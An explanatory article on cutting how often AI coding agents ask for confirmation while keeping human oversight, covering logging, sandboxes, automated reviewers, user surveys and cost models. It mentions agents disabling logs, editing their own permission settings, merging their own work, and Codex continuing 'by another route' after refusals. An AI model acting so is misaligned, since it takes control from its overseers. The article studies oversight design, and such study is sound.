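# Reducing how often AI agents ask for confirmation without weakening human oversight

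## Check-ins and the oversight that remains without them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and takes actions toward a goal that a person has set. It can edit files, run commands, search the web or send an email, then look at the result and pick its next step, whereas a chatbot returns text and stops. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command" or "open this page". Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness. People set the agent's limits in the harness, which can refuse a tool call, record it, or hold it until a person responds.

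A *check-in* is any point at which an agent stops and waits for a person to answer or approve. A *permission prompt* is a check-in about one action, such as running a command. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users complain that this is slow. Many also stop reading what they approve, a decline in attention called *approval fatigue*. Vendors have therefore looked for ways to ask less often. One is the *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and tools an agent can reach, so that fewer of its actions need approval.

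The effect of fewer confirmation requests on human control depends on what people can still do when the agent doesn't ask. Much of the case for fewer prompts is that people can approve less beforehand because they can review and undo more afterwards. This works for some actions and fails badly for others, and the number of prompts is a poor guide to where it works.

### What people can do without a prompt

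*Oversight capacity* is what people can still do about an agent: see its actions (logging), notice trouble (monitoring), stop it (the power to interrupt), reverse its effects (reversibility) and establish afterwards what happened (audit).

Most other forms of oversight depend on logging. The harness records each tool call and its result, so a person can later read what the agent did. Monitoring requires someone to look, or an alarm to reach someone, in time to make a difference. Logging can easily happen without monitoring, as when an agent leaves ten thousand lines of log that nobody opens. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends search, clustering and summaries across agents' records.

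A person can halt an agent mid-task, pause it, or withdraw its access to a tool without waiting for the agent to ask for confirmation. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on Anthropic's own usage data, experienced users check fewer individual actions but interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

Reversibility lets a person restore an earlier state, such as yesterday's copy of a file. Audit lets a person establish, perhaps months later, what the agent did and under whose authority. It requires an *audit log*, a lasting record that the agent cannot alter. An ordinary log can be inadequate for an audit. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a tool history that shows that a message was sent, but not which user request authorised the recipient.

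*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines effective oversight by four conditions: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, being able to know enough about the system and its situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The five parts above supply only the first two. Logging, monitoring and audit give a person epistemic access, while interruption and reversal give causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the person, so permission settings cannot supply them.

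Public documentation describes some oversight controls more often than others. Shi and DiFranzo examined which controls a reader could reconstruct from 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources on agents. Monitoring or records of the agent's actions were clear in 37 of them, a stopping point before a consequential action in 6, and a route to recovery in 2. These counts describe documentation rather than practice, since companies may have controls that they don't publish. One primary coder made the judgements, and the sample favoured sources with plenty of technical detail. Still, a team that removes its confirmation prompts because everything is logged is relying on the control that is easiest to document.

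### One overnight job, changed in four ways

Suppose a developer wants an agent to update her project's dependencies, the packages of other people's code that her program relies on. She starts the job at six in the evening and goes home. A version control system such as Git keeps the project's earlier versions, and a nightly backup covers its database, which is outside version control. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes, and a colleague decides in the morning whether to merge it into the team's main version. The harness logs every command. The agent asks before each command, so at 6:04 it shows a prompt and waits until morning.

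If the agent asks fewer questions, it can edit the list of packages, install the new versions and run the tests without stopping. In the morning the developer can still read every changed line and every command, refuse the merge, and delete the branch. She can no longer refuse each command before it runs, but that matters little for edits on a branch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that removes most prompts. It allows edits inside the project directory without any check because people can review them through version control.

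Some of those commands, however, can affect things outside the branch. Installing a package can run code that its publisher wrote, and a test suite may call a live service. Shi and DiFranzo point out that review at merge time comes too late if tests have called external services, a command has exposed a secret, or the agent has already changed a shared branch. The risk of asking less therefore comes from a handful of commands out of perhaps hundreds.

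Suppose instead that the agent asks for confirmation as often as before but stops recording its commands. Oversight becomes much worse. The developer can still compare the files before and after, but she can't find out what happened in between, such as whether the agent searched the machine for passwords or downloaded something and later removed it. She can still stop the agent if she is watching, and she can still restore the files, but she can't fix an effect she doesn't know about. Monitoring and audit also suffer, since both rely on the record of commands.

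The agent might instead delete the backups, perhaps because an installation failed for lack of disk space. The log may show the deletion, with the time and the exact command, so she can find out what happened and stop the agent from going further. But she can no longer use those backups to repair later damage. If one of the updated packages corrupts the database next week, she will have no earlier copy to restore, and version control won't help with data it never held. This loss is easy to underrate because everything may still seem to work the next morning.

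Finally, the agent merges its own work. The record is complete, the backups exist, and a developer can reverse the merge, but nobody except the agent could have stopped the change before it reached the team. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it keeps the reviewing agent separate from the working one because an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The same pressure applies to an agent that decides whether its own update is good enough. Reversing the merge may also leave customers running the bad version if merging triggered an automatic release because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, reverting a file does not retract a release.

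Anthropic's default rules for what its auto mode should block roughly follow this line. They cover an agent disabling logs, causing irreversible destruction such as mass deletion of cloud storage, pushing changes directly to the main branch, or changing its own permission settings. They don't cover asking fewer questions, which is the purpose of the feature. The rule about permission settings matters for the overnight job too. Deciding that the agent may ask less is one way a developer exercises control over it, so an agent that edits the setting itself takes some of that control away, even if the next twelve hours look identical.

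### A prompt is also a veto

One complication in dropping permission prompts is that they not only inform the user but also block the action until she approves it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a causal distinction between requiring a person's approval and giving her time to object. Required approval is a gate, because the process produces nothing without it. A window for objections is a switch, because the process runs by default but the person can redirect it. Replacing a gate with a switch leaves the user in control only if she can use the switch in time.

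They also separate *synchronous* oversight, in which a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, from *asynchronous* oversight, such as a weekly look through the logs. They say asynchronous oversight corrects the system's future behaviour but doesn't undo the decision already made. This is a serious objection to the idea that later review can simply replace approval. A developer who reads on Friday that the agent deleted Tuesday's backups can change the rules for next week, but her review won't restore the data.

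The objection has less force when an action's effects wait for the review. Baum and Laux count a system as synchronous if it releases its decisions only after a batch review, however long the delay, because a reviewer can still intervene before the decisions take effect. The morning merge works the same way. The agent has already made the edits, so reading them is *asynchronous review*, the examination of an action after it has run while the agent goes on working. The colleague's decision on the merge is still *synchronous approval*, which somebody must give before the action happens. The team has replaced a hundred small approvals with one, at the point where the work starts to affect other people.

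A veto is useful only if people exercise it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts Baum and Laux's scheme and concludes that an approval step provides no oversight when people pass it routinely. A veto may also block less than the user expects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner describes refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, until it stopped asking and continued by another route. Users often want an agent to look for a permitted alternative after a refusal, but this user could not tell whether the new route respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set.

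So removing a prompt may cost little if nobody was reading it. It costs nothing only where a later remedy exists, and a remedy exists under four conditions:

1. The harness records the action.
2. Someone notices that the action was wrong.
3. They notice within the *undo window*, the time after an action in which its effects can still be reversed.
4. The effect can in fact be reversed.

A full remedy requires all four conditions to hold. If, for illustration, each held 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones did, the chance of a full remedy would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Approval beforehand depends on only one thing, which is a person recognising the danger from the request. But a later reviewer can see what the action did, whereas the approver has to guess from the text of a command.

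In the overnight job, each condition can fail separately. An install script may do things that the command log doesn't capture. The log may be complete but go unread. The team may keep backups for seven days and discover the corrupted records on the ninth. And if the agent sends a password to an outside server, that can't be undone at all. The developer can cancel the password, which is *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, but this doesn't reverse the exposure of anything a stranger read in the meantime.

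The last condition is the easiest to take for granted. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. They found that recovery depends on the state captured beforehand and on later changes. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for agent security, has the system save a snapshot before an action so that it can restore the earlier state if review finds harm. It acknowledges that this may not work for sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, and calls for a person to approve irreversible actions of that kind in advance.

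The agent can still ask for confirmation in such cases without sitting idle all night. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for intervention before irreversible actions take effect, and suggests that the software trace which planned steps depend on which. The software can then hold one action until a person reviews it and continue with everything that doesn't depend on it. If the agent needs to change a live database at midnight, it could leave that step for the morning and finish updating the other forty packages.

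### Three replacements for a prompt

Three different arrangements can reduce the number of prompts. Under later human review, a person still judges the action, but only after it has run, and oversight then depends entirely on the four conditions. An *automated reviewer* is a model that replaces the user in allowing or blocking an agent's action before it runs. A sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary because the agent cannot take the actions that would have needed approval.

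An automated reviewer replaces the person who approves an agent's actions, but the approval still happens at the same point. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that Codex keeps the same sandbox, approval policy, and network and file limits, and that only the reviewer of eligible requests changes. An automated reviewer can stop a harmful command in the middle of the night, when a developer who reads the logs the next morning would be too late. But it doesn't make the action any more visible or reversible. If it wrongly approves a command, the developer needs the log and the backup just as much as if there had been no prompt.

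In a sandbox, someone decides beforehand what the agent may touch, and the operating system enforces those limits without anyone judging each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only inside the working directory and reach the internet only through a proxy that restricts which domains they may contact. Commands within those limits run without prompts, and Claude Code asks the user when a command tries to go outside them. Anthropic reports 84 per cent fewer permission prompts in its internal use, but this vendor figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or what people noticed afterwards.

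Someone still has to review an agent's work when the agent runs in a sandbox, because a sandbox can't prevent every problem. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still modify the code. If the sandbox allows access to a package registry, the agent can also install a badly chosen version of a package.

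Product settings make the three easy to confuse. OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers, a sandbox mode that sets what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that sets when it must ask. Its configuration guidance includes a policy called "never", under which Codex doesn't stop for approval. If "never" is combined with a sandbox that confines writing to the project, the agent can't write elsewhere or ask for permission to do so. If it is combined with full access, the agent has no boundary and doesn't need anyone's approval before it acts. The user sees no prompts in either case, and an automated reviewer doesn't help because it has no requests to review.

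In practice, people mix these methods. Among the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69.2 per cent interrupt or redirect agents while they work, 52.3 per cent check the result at the end, and 50.5 per cent set constraints in advance, so many must do more than one. OpenAI says it runs Codex internally with an automated reviewer, a compulsory sandbox, and a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The overnight update could work similarly. The sandbox would allow access to the package registry, the automated reviewer would approve or refuse requests to go anywhere else, the harness would keep a log and the backups out of the agent's reach, and a colleague would read the changes before merging them.

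## What users and developers say is wrong with confirmation prompts

Users of AI agents often complain about too many confirmation prompts, but this complaint covers several different problems. Some users have to click every few seconds, while others can't tell what a command will do. Asking less often helps the first group, but it takes away the second group's chance to refuse a command they still don't understand.

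The evidence comes almost entirely from people who use coding agents, so it may not apply to people whose agents book travel or answer email.

### Where the complaints come from

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then designed a survey based on the interviews. Of the 115 people who gave usable responses, 107 went on to the questions about permission. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, so people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. Among the 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6 per cent said they pay more attention when the stakes are higher, as with requests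 to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They excluded the rest of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because the respondents had finished too quickly. They asked separately how developers review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for reaching the internet, outside services or connected tools.

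Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be that code review gives people something to look at. A *diff*, which shows the lines that changed, is still available after the work is done, whereas reading a password file may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the more serious types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check better when they can see something concrete.

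For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most were issues that users had posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The reports describe confirmed harm in 158 cases, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness with no demonstrated impact in 83. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

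They judged that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had let the agent act without prompts, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. At least six reports fall into both groups. The 105 reports should not be read as failures that users alone caused, because one report can have several causes, and the model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218. Because people post about failures, the collection can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues say users turn prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. This explanation is plausible and fits the interviews, but it isn't based on a count.

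*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys approval designs in 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask the user to approve actions while the agent runs. This position paper has no user study, so it is better evidence of what prompts contain than of how people react to them. It also claims that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, which seems to conflict with the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex.

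### Seven complaints

Some complaints in these sources are about being asked at all, and others are about the timing or quality of the question.

1. **Answering takes time.** One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of being faster. Zhong and colleagues ran several coding agents on 112 small tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting. The average number of stops per task ranged from 0.4 for Codex to 2.2 for Google's Gemini CLI, even though the test software chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. Claude Code averaged 0.9, or nearly one interruption for each operation. This is an objection to being asked at all.

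2. **Work stops while the user is away.** The objection here is to the timing, since the same user might happily answer an hour earlier. It also has the thinnest evidence. Zhong and colleagues state that frequent prompts stall the agent, but none of these studies measured how long agents wait. The cost can still be far larger than the time spent answering. In the overnight update, the developer loses a night's work to a question that the agent could have asked before she left.

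3. **There are too many prompts to read.** "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues. Wang and colleagues say a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. This too is an objection to being asked, or at least to being asked so often, but lost time is only part of the trouble. A person who has stopped reading will also miss the one request that deserved a refusal.

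4. **The prompt shows a command but not its effect.** Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked permission to run a short script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to decode all this to learn that one word would change. Short commands can be worse. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. The complaint is about the quality of the question, and a preview of the files that will change would answer it better than silence.

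5. **The user can't judge the answer.** Wang and colleagues observe that the raw text of a command usually lets technical users judge it, but not other people. Some products show even less and simply ask whether to allow the action. This is again about quality, though a preview may not be enough. A list of affected system files is no use to someone who doesn't know what those files do. Such a person needs an explanation in ordinary words, or someone else to make the decision.

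6. **Trivial and grave actions get the same treatment.** People who make this complaint object to being asked about the trivial ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that low-risk actions should go ahead automatically, risky ones should need approval, and some should never be possible. Sorting by type of action is only a start, however. As Salerno and colleagues point out, deleting a file that is easy to restore is very different from making a system change that nobody can reverse.

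7. **The agent asks again about something the user has already authorised.** The objection is to being asked a second time. Most products offer some way to remember an answer, but the remembered rule often fits badly. In the one-word edit above, Codex offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have allowed that kind of edit to any file, while a rule for the exact script would have been useless because the agent would probably never write the same script again. Repeated requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox cause similar annoyance, and Zhong and colleagues say they push users to turn the sandbox off.

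Complaints that prompts are time-consuming, too numerous, trivial or repetitive are good reasons for fewer check-ins. The complaint that agents sit idle while they wait for an answer is a reason for fewer check-ins that hold up the work, which may only mean asking at a different point. Complaints that prompts are unreadable or unanswerable are different, because removing the prompts would end the complaints but leave users just as uninformed.

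In another test, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 routine-looking jobs, such as cleaning up a project or checking its code for errors, in which the command secretly deleted or overwrote other files. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, ran into a restriction and asked to run it outside. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do. Even a user who read every word could have found no reason to refuse, and showing fewer prompts wouldn't have helped much either. Zhong and colleagues' solution is a filesystem that shows an agent's changes and holds them back until the user accepts them.

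The usual remedy for repeated prompts is an "always allow" option, but users may not notice that each click on it widens what the agent may do, and that the permission stays in place when the task changes. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, with any way to narrow the permissions again. A user who clicks "always allow" twenty times in an afternoon can therefore end up with an agent that has far more freedom than they would have agreed to all at once.

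### What people want to keep or gain

Few of these users and developers want agents that never ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 22.4 per cent refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

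Developers often want check-ins about the task rather than about danger. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 per cent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers also tended to want check-ins about problems they had already run into. Of those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63 per cent wanted it to check in when its use exceeded expectations, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A permission prompt for each command doesn't help much with any of this, because an agent can work on the wrong problem for an hour without exceeding its permissions.

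For some kinds of access, people would rather have a fixed limit than be asked each time. Salerno and colleagues found that 61.7 per cent of respondents would never let an agent reach sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent would never give it root or sudo (administrator) access. One respondent wanted agents confined to chosen folders and tools so that they wouldn't need to pay attention constantly. This is probably the best suggestion in any of these studies, because it would both reduce prompts and tighten control.

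When Salerno and colleagues asked what people wanted to gain, 57.9 per cent chose lasting records or audit logs, 56.1 per cent chose finer control over permissions and resources, and 45.8 per cent wanted to see what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". Wu and colleagues put an open question to developers about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and coded 175 answers:

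| What the answer asked for | Share of 175 answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% |
| Seeing what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 34% |
| Ways to undo or contain mistakes | 19% |

An answer could count in more than one row, and 59 per cent asked for at least one of the last three.

Undo comes last, which counts against the idea that people would accept fewer approvals in exchange for it. But these were answers to an open question, and people may not think to mention a safeguard they already have for code through version control. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relies on backups and Git to undo changes. There is still stronger evidence that developers want limits and records than that they want better undo.

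Wanting a record also doesn't mean using one. Only 20 per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit what their agents do. Perhaps their tools make this difficult, or perhaps people want to have an audit log but hope never to need it.

Reading the record afterwards can also be as tiring as answering prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1 per cent of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Salerno and colleagues recommend highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent reached, instead of showing people more.

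### Why habitual approval isn't evidence of trust

One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that with three hours until a deadline, they read nothing, test the result and ship it if it works. Another said that after seeing enough similar requests, "I stopped caring". In a usage record, their approvals would look the same as those of someone who had studied each request and agreed with it. The 93 per cent approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code therefore doesn't show how often users studied a request before approving it.

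Some products learn from past answers when to stop asking. If a tired user approves forty requests in a row without paying attention, the software may treat the forty-first as something the user wants and give the agent more freedom. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as a preference. Even real trust can be a poor guide. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to."

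People's reports of their own attention are also unreliable. In the same survey, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, yet only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully. Of the survey's respondents, 73.0 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. The survey and interview figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups answered in different ways, but the gap is a reason to treat the favourable self-reports with caution.

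Wu and colleagues' main result, 64 per cent, isn't a rate of mistakes, because approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. Some respondents may also have seen few prompts for a given type of action, because agents differ in what they ask about and allowlists let developers approve some actions in advance. The survey didn't ask about allowlists.

In the survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. Hearing about problems seems unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one point in time can't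 show which came first, but the finding suggests that warning developers about the risks won't be enough to make them read prompts.

Wu and colleagues offer four hypotheses for future studies, all of them untested:

- Prompts that preview an action's effects lead to closer review and better decisions, and not only to more confidence.
- Developers who watch an agent and interrupt it when needed review its approval requests less closely.
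- Developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.
- Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, rather than the other way round.

The hypothesis about previews is the first one to test for anyone who wants to fix unreadable prompts, because previews may only make people feel surer as they approve the same bad actions. The hypothesis about the number of requests matters just as much to the case for asking less. Fewer prompts would save time either way, but they would improve the remaining decisions only if people read ten prompts more carefully than they read a hundred.

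## When asking first costs less than reviewing afterwards

Every permission prompt takes some of the user's attention, and the great majority concern harmless actions. Later review takes less attention per action because a person can look through many at once, but by then any damage has already happened. Which approach is better depends mainly on how often people catch a bad action at the prompt and how much of the damage a later reviewer can undo.

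### One action, approved first or reviewed later

The comparison below is a simple illustration invented for this section, and its values are assumptions. It covers a single action by an agent, such as changing a customer database.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the action is bad | 0.001 |
| L | Loss from a bad action that nobody stops or repairs | $10,000 |
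| h | Share of bad actions that people catch when prompted | 0.136 or 0.8 |
| c | Cost of asking | $0.20 |
| v | Cost of reviewing later | $0.05 |
| r | Share of bad actions that later review catches | 0.5 |
| w | Chance that this falls within the undo window | 0.8 |
| ρ | Share of the loss that undoing reverses | 0.9 |
| u | Cost of undoing | $200 |

The expected costs per action are:

Prompt: c + q(1 − h)L

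Later review: v + q[L − rw(ρL − u)]

With a prompt, the user pays c every time and suffers the loss only if the action is bad and they approve it anyway. With later review, a bad action always causes the loss before the review happens. The reviewer can then recover ρL at a cost of u, but only if they notice the problem and act within the undo window. With no review of any kind, the average loss would be $10 per action (0.001 × $10,000).

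The lower value of h is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that value, the prompt costs $0.20 + 0.864 × $10, or $8.84. Later review costs $6.53. It catches 40 per cent of bad actions in time (0.5 × 0.8), and each catch saves $8,800 after the cost of the repair.

| Case | Prompt | Later review |
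|---|---|---|
| Inattentive approver (h = 0.136) | $8.84 | $6.53 |
| Attentive approver (h = 0.8) | $2.20 | $6.53 |
| Inattentive approver, nothing reversible | $8.84 | $10.05 |
| Attentive approver, nothing reversible | $2.20 | $10.05 |

An attentive approver makes the prompt much cheaper than later review. If nothing is reversible (ρ = 0 and u = 0), later review costs $10.05, five cents more than not looking at all. It might still help prevent the next mistake, but the formula doesn't include that benefit. Even the inattentive approver, who catches about one bad action in seven, does better than later review in this case, because a reviewer can't recover anything from an email that has already reached the wrong person.

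The prompt is cheaper whenever

h > rw(ρ − u/L) + (c − v)/(qL)

With the assumed values, the right-hand side is 0.352 + 0.015, so people need to catch about 37 per cent of bad actions for asking first to cost less than reviewing afterwards. Almost all of that threshold comes from how much later review can recover, and the extra fifteen cents that a prompt costs adds very little. So at these stakes, the better reason to drop the prompt is that people click without looking, since the time they spend clicking hardly matters.

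If the possible loss is $100 instead of $10,000, the average loss is ten cents per action. Even for a perfectly attentive user, the time spent answering a prompt would then cost more than the answer could save on average. This supports the complaint about prompts for trivial actions.

A team can also use both methods. If the later reviewer is just as good at catching actions the approver missed, the combined cost is $5.85 with the inattentive approver and $1.55 with the attentive one, lower than either method alone. That assumption is probably too generous, since a command that looked harmless at the prompt may also look harmless in the log. If the possible loss is $1,000, adding an inattentive approver raises the cost from $0.77 for later review alone to $0.87 for both.

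### How good the approver has to be

Rules for when an agent should ask often assume that the person will give the right answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold from the cost of a person's labour and the cost of an error. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure. If we instead set the labour cost at $0.20 and the error cost at $10,000, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.998 per cent sure.

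Their rule has no equivalent of h. Adding one changes the threshold less than one might expect. If the person catches only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, the agent should still ask unless it is more than 99.985 per cent sure. So a poor approver can be better than no review but worse than a decent later review.

The agent's own confidence is also a bad source for q. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. They used how often each model chose to ask to estimate how accurate it thought it was, then compared that estimate with its actual accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Some models preferred to act once they were about 54 per cent accurate, while others preferred to ask even above 91 per cent. Further training on worked examples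 brought one small model close to the ideal rule, but it needed to be told how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, its share of correct choices fell from 100 to about 84 per cent. These were single yes-or-no predictions, so the results may not carry over to shell commands, but a team would be unwise to let an agent skip prompts because it reports being sure.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) does allow for a reviewer who makes mistakes. In it, a junior AI agent can hand its work to a senior one. The cost of handing over is a fee plus the loss that follows if the senior agent fails, which has nearly the same form as the cost of a prompt. But a junior agent that is 99.9 per cent likely to succeed gains nothing by handing the job to a senior agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A person who catches 80 per cent of bad actions at a prompt can still help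 the junior agent, because the person only has to refuse the rare bad action and let the others through. People who often refuse good actions would help less, and the illustration above leaves those refusals out.

Small changes in the assumed quality of human review can have a large effect on how many cases go to people. In *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether agents are reliable enough to deploy, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 deployment policies sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

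The value of h varies enough between experiments to change which policy is cheaper. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants whose only protection was the prompt approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, so they caught about 60 per cent. With that value, the prompt in the illustration costs $4.23, which is less than later review.

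The number of prompts may change h. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every bad action up to a certain number of prompts. After that, each prompt lowers the share caught by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. A reviewer who can handle 25 prompts before tiring catches 60 per cent of bad actions at the 45th prompt and 20 per cent at the 65th. With the figures from the cost illustration, later review costs less from about the 57th prompt onwards.

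In Turan's simulation with the same capacity of 25, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action. When the reviewer was sent only 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some ran without review. These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and the 125 test actions were deliberately difficult. They show how asking less could improve safety, but they aren't evidence that people tire at this rate.

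### The cost of waiting

The $0.20 in the illustration covers about ten seconds of a developer's time at $72 an hour, but not the time an agent sits idle until someone answers. With an attentive approver, asking first costs less than later review until the cost of asking reaches $4.53, or just under four minutes at the same rate. An overnight job that stops at 6:04 in the evening to wait for an answer could easily cost more than that.

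Asking doesn't have to leave an agent idle, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the costs of notifying a person, of their answer and of delay. In its model, an agent that asks the user for missing information can keep working and searching its records in the meantime, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early instead of following the common habit of asking only when stuck, because the reply can arrive while it is busy.

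Several agents may also need the same person at once. The best question to answer first then depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking agents by separate scores will sometimes give the wrong order. Across 864 synthetic cases, Wang, Liu and Wang's method had an average cost 18 to 31 per cent lower than three common rules for when to ask. Their model covers missing information and assumes that every answer is correct, so the results don't show whether people would spot a dangerous command.

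### Different checks for different actions

The burden of reviewing an action afterwards depends so much on whether the action can be undone that it makes little sense to treat all actions alike. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose software that chooses how to handle each tool call, with options that include running it directly, verifying it automatically, trying it in a sandbox and asking a person to approve it. The software adds up the remaining risk, the computation required and the disruption of interrupting someone, then picks the option with the lowest total. It can use the sandbox only for changes that are reversible or that allow a trial run, and it reserves human approval for actions that can't be fully reversed.

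They tested this in a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each. When the software ranked actions only by their chance of failure, 14.75 per cent of tasks had a harmful side effect. The full method reduced this to 7.02 per cent with the same amount of computation. A much simpler rule, which multiplied the chance of failure by the size of the consequence, did slightly better at 5.82 per cent, but it sent 12.6 per cent of actions to a person, compared with 8.7 per cent for the full method. The full method therefore interrupts people less often for a similar level of harm.

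Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to matching the check to how reversible the action is. When they restricted the software to automatic verification, the share of harmful tasks rose to 15.53 per cent. But this also removed the sandbox and human approval, the simulation's two strongest checks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility. The simulation also assumes that human approval removes 96 per cent of failures. If approvers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, sending irreversible actions to a person would help far less.

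Checks on individual actions can also miss a risk that builds up across many of them. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) describes how agents working for the same organisation may each stay within their own limits while their combined losses exceed what the organisation can bear, particularly if the same event triggers them all. For example, a wrong price in a shared catalogue could lead fifty purchasing agents to overpay on the same afternoon. In Mohammadi's controlled study, checks on individual effects allowed total exposure of up to 48 times the set limit. A running account of possible irreversible losses, which blocks any action that would exceed the limit, kept the total within the limit whenever it recorded the right amount for each action. How to set those amounts is still an unsolved problem.

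Zhang and colleagues also tried a running budget within a single task, which raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.02 to 11.82 per cent with the same amount of computing. This happened because, once the budget had run out, the software used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. The two results are compatible, since a running total can work as a hard limit on irreversible losses across many agents and still be a poor way to decide which action in one task a person should review.

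### Where to check during a long task

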